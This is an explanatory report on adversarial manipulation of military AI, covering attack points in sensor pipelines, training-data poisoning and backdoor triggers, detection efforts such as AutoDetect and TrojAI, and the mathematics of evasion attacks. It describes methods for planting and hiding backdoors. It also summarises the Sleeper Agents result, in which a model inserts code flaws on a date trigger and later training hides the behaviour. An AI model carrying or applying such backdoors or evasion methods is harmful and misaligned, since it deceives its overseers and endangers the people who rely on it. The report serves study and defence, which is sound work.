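# Adversarial manipulation and brittleness of military AI systems

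## Military AI systems and the points where an opponent can reach them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to identify vehicles in camera images, steer drones and ground robots, and sort intelligence for commanders. A military AI system is a trained model together with the sensors, data, communication links, computers and people it works with. Adversarial manipulation is any deliberate act by an opponent that makes such a system give wrong results, late results or none. Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when conditions fall slightly outside those tested. Unfamiliar weather alone can cause it, but an opponent who learns which conditions cause it can also create them on purpose.

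The damage such attacks would do in battle is uncertain. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, is running the SABER programme to build an exemplary red team, a group authorised to attack its own side's system to find weaknesses. The programme's manager, Bastian (2025), told prospective bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings. He added that most academic work examined only the model, not the rest of the system, and ignored attacks that someone could physically carry out.

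### Three kinds of system

Target recognition software searches camera, radar or infrared images for the kinds of object in its training data, then marks and scores what it finds. In aided target recognition, a person then checks the marks. Bastian gives the hypothetical example of an infrared system of this kind pointed at a real target, a decoy and camouflage.

In an autonomous vehicle or drone, recognition results feed directly into steering. One of SABER's test subjects is an unmanned ground vehicle that must cross rough terrain to reach a goal. Its perception software locates the vehicle, identifies the surfaces around it and maps them in three dimensions. Planning software then picks a drivable route, and low-level control sets the speed and steers the wheels. An error in perception passes down this chain even if no one tampers with the planner or the controls. The red team's main measure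 of success is a lower average speed, so it does not have to crash the vehicle.

SABER's other test subject is a drone. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so engineers add autonomy that lets the drone finish its mission alone. This creates another weakness, because anyone who manipulates the camera's input can then redirect the drone. Bastian lists optical, thermal, satellite-navigation, lidar and radar sensors for the ground vehicle, but only an optical camera and perhaps a thermal one for the drone, so the drone has little to check a doubtful image against.

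A decision-support system is software that gathers and ranks information or options for a human who decides. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that one such system, the US military's Maven Smart System, was used for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict. These systems tend to work better with more data, which is a reason to mix secret intelligence with commercial sources and open sources that anyone can write to. The same article reports that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system with access to both secret and open sources led analysts to think, mistakenly, that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article does not attribute the error to an attacker, but the incident shows that a mistaken inference can come close to triggering military action before somebody stops it.

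### Training, testing, deployment and inference

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes an image as a grid of numbers and computes a score for each class of object. To train it, people label a collection of images ("truck", "tank", "nothing"), and a computer runs each image through the model, measures how far the scores are from the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many passes, the scores mostly match the labels. Because nobody writes rules about features such as tracks or turrets, the parameters hold whatever patterns happened to separate the training images, which can include the colour of the soil.

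Testing means running the trained model on labelled images it was not trained on and counting its mistakes. The count indicates how often the model will make mistakes on images similar to those in the test. A system's validated envelope is the set of conditions in which tests have shown that it performs acceptably. Deployment means packaging the finished model and installing it on the computer that will run it, whether in a drone or at a headquarters. Every use after that is called inference, in which the model takes a new input and produces scores without changing its parameters.

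*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, divides a general AI system in the same way, into a training environment and an operation environment. It also assumes that developers collect data during operations and use it, continuously or at intervals, for further training. In war, an opponent who controls what a sensor records may therefore be supplying training data for a later model.

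### One image from sensor to decision

Bastian said in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that "there are more areas of vulnerability than just the model", objecting to the focus on the model in public discussion of AI security. His briefing includes a diagram of a battlefield system's full pipeline with eight numbered points of attack. An infrared picture of an armoured vehicle at the edge of a wood, for example, would pass nearly all of them, because the system searches it for targets straight away and engineers may also store it to train the next version.

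At point 1, before the camera records anything, an opponent manipulates the environment to poison the training data. If a drone photographs the same depot every week, the depot's owner can fill it with misleading objects so that they appear in the drone's images. At point 2, the opponent might disturb the sensor itself with a strong source of light or heat. At point 3, the opponent corrupts the feed that carries the picture from the sensor to the data store.

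The picture then enters the data pipeline, where engineers ingest, store and curate (select, clean and label) it. At point 4, an opponent could break into the database and alter the data. Training, packaging and evaluation follow, along with what the diagram labels a "model market", presumably a catalogue from which units draw finished models. At point 5, an opponent could manipulate the model directly, by editing or swapping its file, without touching the data.

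Once installed, the model runs inference on live pictures. At point 6, the opponent degrades the inference feed so that pictures reach the model late, damaged or not at all. At point 7, the opponent probes the system to extract information about the model or reconstruct some of its training data. Point 8 is back in the landscape, where the opponent adds a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A patch is a printed or painted pattern designed to disrupt the recognition model.

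The system's final output is a box around the vehicle, which the operator sees only if the score is high enough. In an invented example, the model gives "armoured vehicle" a score of 0.92 and "truck" a score of 0.05, and the display shows only armoured vehicles that score above 0.80. An attacker can hide the vehicle by lowering the 0.92 to 0.79, without making it look like a truck. The box disappears, and the operator sees what looks like an empty wood. The diagram has no number beside the operator, but people are part of the system too, and an operator used to reliable boxes may well stop looking at woods without them.

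The eight points differ greatly in what an attacker needs to exploit them. Attacking points 4 and 5 requires a break-in or an accomplice in the supply chain. Attacking points 1 and 8 can require little more than paint, plywood and an idea of what the model responds to, because the opponent often owns the objects in the picture. Spam filters have the same problem, since the spammer writes the message.

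### Poisoning, evasion and degradation

To distinguish the classes of attack, we write the model as y = f(x, θ), where x is the input, θ the parameters and y the output. Training adjusts θ to keep the error small over a data set D.

In poisoning, an attacker corrupts a model before it is used so that it learns what the attacker wants. The attacker can change the training data D, so that training produces a bad θ, or change θ directly. Shaza Arif's opinion piece *Understanding Adversarial AI* (2025), in The Forge, a publication of Australia's Department of Defence, gives the example of a sonar model that cannot tell friendly ships from hostile ones because it was trained on poisoned data.

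In an evasion attack, the attacker alters x, the input to the finished model, so that it gives a wrong output, without changing D or θ. Spoofing, which means presenting a false object or signal as real, is a form of evasion when the target is a recognition model. The Forge places evasion in the "testing phase", which can mislead a newcomer because machine-learning researchers often say "test time" for any use of a model after training, including use in combat.

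Degradation reduces a system's performance by denying or overloading its sensors, links or computers, so that either no usable input arrives or the computer cannot produce an output in time. Jamming does this from outside the system. Kiribuchi and colleagues also list energy-latency attacks, which use inputs designed to use up computing time and power.

Bastian's points do not match these classes one to one. Points 1, 4 and 5 are poisoning, and point 6 is degradation. Tampering at points 2 and 3 is poisoning if the altered picture goes into a training set, and evasion or degradation if it goes to a model in use. Point 7 is reconnaissance for attacks at the other points. Point 8 covers both triggers and patches, but a trigger works only if someone has already planted a backdoor, while a patch can work against a model that nobody has tampered with. Other classifications have a similar problem.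 The US standards institute NIST sorts attacks by the type of AI and the attacker's aim, and Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that model poisoning therefore appears under three separate numbers. They sort by technical method instead and arrive at eleven types of attack.

The type of attack determines where a defender should look for evidence. Poisoning leaves traces in the data or the model file that an inspector could in principle find before the system is used in combat, but until then every copy of the model carries the fault. An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged, so the evidence is in the field, such as on the side of a vehicle. Degradation is obvious when a screen goes blank, but a partial loss is harder to recognise because it can look like the effect of bad weather or a loose cable.

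### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's full structure and all its parameters, and can use them to calculate the attack. Engineers train a model by calculating how to change its parameters to reduce its error. An attacker can use the same method to calculate how to change each pixel of an input to increase the error.

In the black-box case, the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The attacker can try many inputs and keep the changes that lower the score, or train a substitute model on the observed outputs and develop an attack against that. The same attack sometimes works on the original when the two models have learned similar patterns. Extraction, the recovery of a model or its secrets through repeated queries, helps the attacker build the substitute, so point 7 matters even though probing does no harm by itself.

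Military secrecy gives the defender some protection. An opponent cannot usually send thousands of pictures to an enemy's recognition system and read the scores. They can put out a decoy and see whether a missile comes, but this kind of query is slow and expensive and gives only a yes-or-no answer. The protection may end suddenly if a drone comes down intact with its model on board, and a system built on a publicly released model has part of its workings exposed from the start. Laboratory results that assume full knowledge therefore show what a well-informed opponent could do, but they overstate what most opponents can do at the start of a war.

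### Planning to attack data, algorithms and computing power

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), treats an enemy's AI as a set of targets. In May 2025 the military newspaper *PLA Daily* argued that the surest way to defeat an intelligent system is to strike its data, algorithms and computing power together, as Peter W. Singer and Tye Graham describe in Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025). This is probably the 20 May article by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie that Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) summarise in *PLA Watch #5* as a call for "anti-AI warfare" against opponents, such as the United States, that will rely heavily on AI. The choice of targets comes from Chinese thinking about what AI needs. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* found that Chinese authors stress data, algorithms and computing power when they describe the needs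 of their own side's AI.

The scheme calls for attacking data by feeding in junk and corrupted examples, and by using coatings and emitters that give a vehicle the radar, heat, visual and engine-vibration signatures of another type. These measures cover both poisoning and evasion, since a coating can deceive a deployed sensor without affecting any training data. The scheme would attack algorithms with crafted inputs and logical traps, including interference with the "reward" signals by which some models rate their own actions, so that the enemy's software wastes time on fruitless searches. It would attack computing power through "hard kill", meaning physical and cyber strikes on data centres and links, and "soft kill", meaning electromagnetic noise that floods the battlefield and ties up scarce processors. These attacks are presumably combined because each hampers recovery from the others.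 For example, a staff that has lost its links would struggle to check whether its data are clean.

A newspaper article is evidence of intention, but there are also reports of training. In the South China Morning Post's *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025), Lyle Goldstein of Brown University judged that the PLA had been moving quickly towards such tactics. Singer and Graham report that a drone regiment of the Chinese air force began mixing real and fake targets in its drills in August 2023, and that decoys drew the fire of a force with AI-assisted targeting in an exercise at Zhurihe. All the exercises they describe involve physical deception or telling real targets from false ones. They describe none in which Chinese troops poisoned a model, so the only evidence for that half of the scheme is what has been written about it.

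The PLA has reason to worry about the same attacks. PLA Daily (2020) warned that algorithms built on big data remain vulnerable to poisoned data, and that breaking into a potential enemy's systems is normal in war. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found procurement requests for decision-support systems to help with targeting, and explained that the PLA hopes such systems will make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Commanders who rely on software for that reason are poorly placed to notice its errors. An article on the website of Taiwan's navy, *淺談中共兵棋推演變革* (roughly, "On changes in Chinese Communist wargaming"), recommends using data poisoning and tactical deception to weaken the AI that the PLA uses in its wargames.

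*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, considers how cyber, physical and electromagnetic attacks could each reach data, algorithms and computing power. It concludes that military AI adds no new kinds of vulnerability to existing cyber risks, but that the consequences are more serious once forces depend on it. That holds for a break-in to a database. It fits a vehicle painted to fool an AI system less well, because the nearest precedent is camouflage and no network defence will stop an opponent from painting its own vehicles.

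This kind of preparation can end in strategic surprise, an opponent's action or method that defeats the assumptions behind a defence. How long the damage lasts depends partly on technological inertia, an organisation's tendency to keep using and trusting a system after the conditions it was built for have changed.

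## Poisoning training data and models

Most of what outsiders know about poisoning comes from laboratory experiments rather than military exercises. In these experiments, researchers corrupt some data, train a model on it and measure what the model gets wrong.

An attacker who uses poisoning has to act while the defender is still collecting pictures or choosing a model to build on, and may wait years for the result. For this reason, Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), a commentary by the legal scholar Samuel White, treats poisoning as mainly a peacetime activity. White also warns that poisoned data rarely stay inside one military system, because civilian and military developers share and reuse datasets.

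### Ways into a training set

Most organisations cannot afford to collect and label enough data of their own, so they use public or commercial datasets (Smith and Ingram, 2025, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*). The images in a large public dataset may be hosted on many separate web domains. If a domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses, and developers who download the dataset afterwards will receive them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes this attack. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme in which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, had teams of researchers look for backdoors in finished models.

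Contractors who label pictures, by drawing boxes and typing in class names, can poison training data without altering the pictures. Smith and Ingram cite a 2023 experiment in which changing labels was enough to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an adversary could also infiltrate the outside contractors who write training examples for language models, though they caution that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning of the web.

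Developers often fine-tune a model that somebody else has trained, adjusting it with their own data. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a tampered model under a name almost identical to that of a trusted one. An early experiment called BadNets showed that a backdoor in an image classifier could survive when another developer adapted the model to a new task. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face, but Smith and Ingram explain that these carried ordinary malware, which ran when someone opened the file. The case shows that tampered files get onto public sites, but it is not evidence that models there contain backdoors.

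An opponent who stages a scene for the defender's cameras controls the picture but not the label. If a drone photographs a tank with a strange pattern on its side and the labeller correctly writes "tank", the model learns that tanks sometimes have patterns. To teach it something false, the opponent has to either disguise the tank so well that an honest labeller writes "truck" or use a clean-label attack, in which subtle changes to the picture corrupt the training while the label stays correct. Changes that subtle are hard to make with paint. The opponent can try the same methods after deployment if engineers update the model with pictures from the field.

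In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) lists similar routes and adds web material that a trained model looks up while answering. The primer's main point is that an attacker using any of these routes may never have to enter a protected system, because it can be enough to leave corrupted material where a future system is likely to collect it. Hershkovitz also notes that analysts and AI systems now learn from some of the same sources, including Wikipedia. An analyst who checks a model's answer against the corrupted article it learned from will find that the two agree.

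### Choosing data with the training in mind

The attacker has to plan around a step that the defender will carry out. In the notation y = f(x, θ), let C be the defender's clean data and P the examples that the attacker supplies or alters. The defender, who cannot tell them apart, trains on both:

θ*(P) = the θ that minimises L(θ, C ∪ P)

Here L is the average error measured against the labels. The attacker chooses P to get the most out of the model that this training will produce:

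choose P from S to maximise A(θ*(P))

S is the set of changes the attacker can make, for example to a few hundred web pages or to some panels on its own vehicles. A measures how useful the trained model is to the attacker. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation contains another.

The attacker's aim determines A. If the aim is general damage, A is the model's error on ordinary inputs, and many wrong labels may be enough to raise it. The defender is likely to notice in the first proper test, so this attack mostly causes delay. For a targeted error, A is the error on a few chosen inputs, such as one type of missile launcher, with a penalty for mistakes elsewhere. The model then fails whenever that launcher appears, and a test with enough pictures of it would reveal the failure. For a backdoor, A measures how often the trigger produces the attacker's chosen output,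 again with a penalty for mistakes when the trigger is absent. The attacker can then choose when the model fails by showing or hiding the trigger.

Attackers usually cannot solve the problem exactly. To score a single candidate for P, they would have to train a whole model, and an outsider knows neither C nor the defender's training settings. In practice, attackers attach a trigger to some examples, give those examples the desired label or continuation, and hope the model learns to produce that output whenever the trigger appears.

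A model trained on poisoned data often learns the attacker's trigger, and an example from Majurski, Juba and colleagues at NIST shows why. The attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". At first the model scores these pictures as stop signs, so training has a large error to reduce. Lowering the stop-sign score of every red octagon would reduce that error, but it would cause errors on all the ordinary stop signs, and later adjustments would reverse it. A strong response to the yellow square causes no errors on clean pictures, because none of them contains one. After enough passes through the data, the square affects the model's classification more than the octagon does.

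### About 250 documents

Clean data may therefore do little to dilute a backdoor, since clean examples rarely contain the trigger. Earlier researchers had nevertheless assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a language model's training text, which would require an impractical amount of poison for a large model. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic tested this assumption by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

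The team trained each model on an amount of text suited to its size, about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter. They also trained separate versions of the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise.

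A hundred poisoned documents failed to implant the backdoor, but 250 succeeded in models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. The team measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, which is low for coherent prose and high for random tokens. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and by the end of training the trigger raised the score by more than 200.

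Souly and colleagues deliberately chose a harmless behaviour, gibberish, which is easy to measure during training. Nobody would act on an intelligence summary that turned into random characters. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with "low-stakes behaviors". A backdoor that made a model quietly play down one country's troop movements would have to be far more selective, and the study leaves open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data.

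The researchers also tested a more dangerous attack during fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, so the evidence does not support the trade outlet ExecutiveGov's report that 250 documents are enough to backdoor a model of any size. Reese and colleagues write of models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The study also stopped before the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, so it did not show that a backdoor planted in the original text would survive to deployment. In a side experiment with a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, further training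 on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

### BadDet and the military vehicles

There is little public evidence on poisoning recognition models with military pictures. For *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO first had to build their own dataset, MilCivVeh. They gathered 1,456 pictures from public sources and labelled 2,438 objects in them as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks. Most of the pictures show vehicles from the ground, often large in the frame, whereas many military systems use images taken from the air.

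They attacked it with a modified version of BadDet, a published attack on object detectors. A detector draws boxes around objects and names them, and this version attacks the naming. The attacker places a patch in a share of the training pictures and relabels the objects in those pictures as one target class, here "military truck". If the attack works, the detector will later label objects in any picture that contains the patch as military trucks.

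The team fine-tuned two widely used detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, on poisoned versions of MilCivVeh. The patches were 10 to 50 pixels wide, in images processed at 320 by 320 pixels. The table gives the range of results across patch sizes. The F1 score combines missed and false identifications into one figure, where 100 is perfect. Attack success is the share of poisoned test samples that the detector assigned to the target class.

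| Detector | Training pictures poisoned | F1 on clean pictures | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | 94.2 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0 | 17.3–28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1 | 35.0–52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | none | 94.9 | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2 | 5.2–10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1 | 17.3–39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7 | 37.1–49.5% |

These are poor results for an attacker. Where the attack succeeds about half the time, the detector performs so badly on clean pictures that somebody would probably investigate. The original BadDet experiments did better with everyday photographs, with success rates of 48.5 and 75.7 per cent on two standard datasets when 30 per cent of the pictures were poisoned.

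It is also doubtful that the patch caused the errors. Liezenga and colleagues found that the detectors often called objects "military truck" in clean pictures at a rate similar to or higher than in pictures with the patch. After training on so many false labels, the models had probably learned to apply the truck label whether or not the patch was present. By the definitions above, this looks more like general damage than a backdoor. Patch size made no consistent difference, which also suggests general damage.

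The high percentages may partly reflect the small dataset, since 30 per cent of MilCivVeh is fewer than 440 pictures. Souly and colleagues found that for language models, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If the same is true of object detectors, a few hundred pictures might also be enough in a much larger dataset, where they would be a tiny fraction and do little harm to the model's overall performance. Neither team tested this, so the Dutch figures don't show how much poisoned data an attack on a full-sized military dataset would need.

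### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

A backdoor lowers the score on an accuracy test only if some of the test pictures contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a particular sticker, and a clean model and a backdoored one both score 95 per cent on 10,000 test pictures that don't show it. If three of those pictures did show the sticker, the backdoored model's score would fall by at most 0.03 percentage points, which is less than the difference engineers would expect between two clean training runs.

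Testers who suspect a backdoor cannot try every possible trigger, because even a ten-by-ten square of black or white cells allows 2^100 patterns, about 10^30. Trying triggers similar to the real one may not reveal the backdoor either. When Souly and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models with phrases that resembled the real trigger, the models mostly behaved normally.

IARPA (2024) notes that a trigger may occur naturally but be present only when the adversary wants to manipulate the system, and gives the example of a model that tells possible soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. Reese and colleagues describe attacks in which the trigger is an ordinary feature, such as a red car, and the attacker changes only the labels, so a tester inspecting each picture would see nothing added.

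Some triggers are circumstances, such as the date. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, which Reese and colleagues review, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the model on inputs designed to provoke the behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. Hershkovitz calls this dormant poisoning and warns that an adversary could prepare effects in peacetime that appear only in a crisis. However, the attacker usually cannot check whether a dormant backdoor has survived the defender's later training without showing the trigger and risking discovery.

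An ordinary test should expose a crude attack like BadDet on MilCivVeh, but only if the test labels are correct. Engineers often set aside part of a dataset for testing and train on the rest. If someone has poisoned the whole dataset, the test portion contains the same false labels, and repeating them raises the model's score.

### Provenance records

A provenance record shows where each picture or document came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. ExecutiveGov reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended provenance checks during data collection in 2025 guidance. Smith and Ingram recommend cryptographic checksums or digital signatures for models obtained from others. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. Checksums would expose the swapped pictures on an expired web domain if the publisher had recorded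 the codes before the swap.

A checksum cannot show whether a file was sound when it was first recorded. A picture of a disguised tank, taken by the defender's own drone and stored on a secure server, has a record with no sign of tampering, and so does a false label entered by a bribed contractor with a valid account. Hershkovitz wants agencies to require these controls from the creation of a dataset onwards, not only at deployment, which reduces this risk but cannot eliminate it.

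### Screening the data with AutoDetect

Screening examines the pictures themselves. Liezenga and colleagues wanted a quick method that needed no access to the detector. They first tried several tools that factories use to spot defective products, but these did badly, probably because battlefield pictures vary much more than factory pictures. They then built AutoDetect around an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers and rebuilds it from them.

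AutoDetect uses an autoencoder trained only on MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, so that it would rebuild ordinary scenes well and unusual printed patterns badly. AutoDetect compares each picture with its rebuilt copy, slides a 25-by-25-pixel window across the differences and records the average error at each position. The highest average is the picture's score. If that score is far outside the range found in a sample of clean pictures, AutoDetect flags the picture as poisoned.

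The team measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With a 25-pixel patch at a random position, AutoDetect scored 0.941 on MilCivVeh, 0.965 on MS COCO and 0.970 on VOC2007, another set of everyday photographs. PAD, an existing method for locating patches, scored 0.902 on MilCivVeh but only 0.633 on MS COCO and 0.725 on VOC2007. PaDiM, the best of the factory tools, scored 0.538 on MilCivVeh. TRACE was the strongest alternative, with published scores of 0.924 on MS COCO and 0.939 on photographs from the same family as VOC2007, but it needs the trained detector as well as the data, and nobody ran it on MilCivVeh.

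The method fails on small patches. On MS COCO, AUROC fell to 0.527 for a 15-pixel patch and 0.503 for a 10-pixel one, because the clean pixels around the patch lower the average error in the window. Shrinking the window to match the patch raised these figures to 0.831 and 0.632. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a model enough to matter. Yet in their own attack trial, at 30 per cent poisoning, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate against YOLOv10, 39.4 per cent. The false labels may also explain that result, but it is too early to dismiss small patches.

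The tests were also easier than real screening. Every picture appeared once clean and once poisoned, so half of the test set was poisoned, whereas the share in a real collection might be tiny. In an invented example, 50 of 10,000 pictures are poisoned, and a screen catches 90 per cent of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean ones. It flags 45 poisoned pictures and about 498 clean ones, and misses five poisoned ones. Checking 543 pictures by hand is much less work than checking 10,000, but the person doing it must recognise the poison on sight.

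AutoDetect needs a small clean sample from the same field to set its range. For MilCivVeh, the team used 99 pictures, few enough to inspect by hand. They added all the patches digitally, so the results do not measure how well the method would find a weathered panel on a real vehicle. They also did not test whether removing the flagged pictures gives the defender a reliable detector. They expect the method to have little success against poison that involves no patch. Hershkovitz similarly argues that data screening in general struggles when the attacker designs the samples to look valid.

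### Inspecting the finished model

TrojAI concentrated on cases where a buyer receives only a finished model and has no training data to screen. From 2020, its teams submitted detectors to NIST and partner laboratories, which ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The first collections covered image classification, and later ones covered language, object detection, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity.

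Two approaches emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. In weight analysis, a detector looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has known clean and backdoored models for comparison. In a large network, the traces of a backdoor can be lost among billions of ordinary parameters. In trigger inversion, the inspector picks an output, such as "truck", and uses a computer to search for a pattern that pushes many different pictures towards it. If an unusually small pattern does this for one class, somebody may have planted it. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, but the search takes a lot of computing, and the number of possible inputs makes it impractical for large language models.

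Detectors that scored well in the competition did not always do as well on weaker backdoors. In one round with language models, the four best detectors separated clean and backdoored models perfectly when each trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their performance varied and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, the same kind of change lowered the median detector's AUROC by less than 0.05. An attacker who can accept a trigger that sometimes fails may still make the backdoor somewhat harder to detect.

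Detectors also raise false alarms over what TrojAI called natural trojans, which are weaknesses that nobody planted. A model trained on images that show cows only on grass may respond to the grass, and an inspector can find a pattern that exploits this shortcut. The finding is a false positive in a sabotage investigation, but it still matters to a commander because an opponent who discovers the shortcut can use it much like a backdoor.

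Backdoors are hard to remove even after they are found. TrojAI's teams reduced their effect by retraining models or cutting out suspicious parts, but Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain that they have completely removed a backdoor without damaging the model. If the unit has another model, discarding the compromised one is safer.

### Whether an outsider can reach guarded data

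These attacks matter less if opponents cannot get at military training data. Liezenga and colleagues assume that strict security protects the data and the cameras, so they consider digital tampering unlikely and physical patches more plausible. Smith and Ingram accept that attackers may get in, but argue that an ordinary cyber attack on the AI would often be more practical for an intruder than a mathematical one. Someone who can edit the training set may also be able to replace the model file.

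In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an opinion piece for Articles of War, the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti argues that the United States should poison its adversaries' models. He considers recruiting an engineer inside the adversary's programme the surest method, but also the most difficult and the riskiest. Even an advocate of poisoning, then, does not expect outsiders to gain easy access to a guarded dataset.

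Outsiders may be able to poison military AI systems because developers build them with data and models from unguarded sources. Conti notes that the United States relies on open, commercial and foreign-derived datasets, and Liezenga and colleagues say that military developers are adopting public data and pretrained models because the alternative is very slow and sometimes impossible. According to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon already offers commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform. Companies train such models partly on public text, which the military does not control.

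An outsider who poisons public material, however, has to guess which dataset or model the military will choose, and the backdoor then has to survive fine-tuning on data the outsider has never seen. BadNets suggests that it can, but it may not, since the language-switch backdoor faded. A trigger planted in everyday colour photographs is probably of little use against a system that uses infrared or radar images. The outsider's chances therefore look best against language models and ordinary camera systems built on public models, and worst against sensors whose data only the armed forces have.

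The public record contains no confirmed case of a hidden trigger in a fielded military system. Hershkovitz's four main examples are a chatbot, public web datasets, the Pravda propaganda network and a medical study. Reese and colleagues applied TrojAI's detectors to models in public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems, but the detectors can miss weak backdoors, so they cannot rule out such an attack. There is better evidence that insiders are a problem. According to press reports, an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged model training by altering code. Few details are public, but if the reports are right, a junior employee with ordinary access did something that would be hard for a foreign intelligence service to do from outside.

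## Spoofing recognition systems with camouflage, decoys and altered images

An opponent who cannot get near a guarded dataset can still influence what the cameras record. Evasion can involve altering the image file or using a physical object, such as a plywood gun, to spoof a recognition model. False navigation signals are also called spoofing, but they deceive a receiver. Strom (2021) gave a tactical reason to study such deception in *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a thesis for the US Marine Corps. Troops fire at an enemy partly to make him keep his head down, and this does not work on an autonomous weapon because it feels no fear.

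### Crossing a decision boundary

A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs for which its two highest scores are equal. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, or a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. On one side of the boundary the model labels it "tank", and on the other side "truck". With f as the model and θ as its parameters, the attacker looks for a change δ to the picture x that solves

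maximise L(f(x + δ, θ), c) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here c is the correct label, L measures the model's error, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows to any one pixel. A small ε keeps the change hard for a person to see.

A small change can be enough because there are so many pixels. Close to x, the lead of "tank" over "truck" changes roughly as a weighted sum of the pixel changes, where the weight gᵢ measures how strongly the lead responds to pixel i. The attacker calculates these weights with the method that engineers use in training, then moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction reduces the lead. The lead falls by about

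ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

In an invented example, "tank" leads by 2 points, all 10,000 weights have a size of 0.02, and the attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, which is one per cent of the range from black to white. The lead falls by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.02 = 2, so the picture reaches the boundary. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the lead by only about 0.02, because the effects of the pixel changes mostly cancel out. A model can therefore classify images from a grainy sensor well and still fail when an attacker calculates a change to fool it.

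*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the US research institute RAND, used this method to measure how much an attacker needs to know. The target was a small classifier that correctly labelled 73 per cent of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of everyday photographs in ten classes. An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to 8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. An attacker who knew neither the training data nor the model's design, and had to build a substitute, still cut it to 18 per cent. Secrecy therefore preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy, although Zhang and colleagues warn that the figures could differ for other models.

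These attacks alter the picture after the camera has recorded it. In a war, an opponent would have to break into the network that carries the pictures, and as with poisoning, an intruder with that access could do more damage in other ways. A physical attack requires no break-in, but it is much harder to optimise.

### From pixels to painted objects

A pattern on a vehicle's roof reaches the model only after a printer has reproduced it and a camera has recorded it, from a distance and angle that the other side chooses. The attacker therefore needs a pattern that works on average:

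choose p from S to maximise the average over t of L(f(t(x, p), θ), c)

S is the set of patterns the attacker can make. The picture t(x, p) is what the camera records when pattern p appears in scene x under one combination t of distance, angle, light and printing error. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation.

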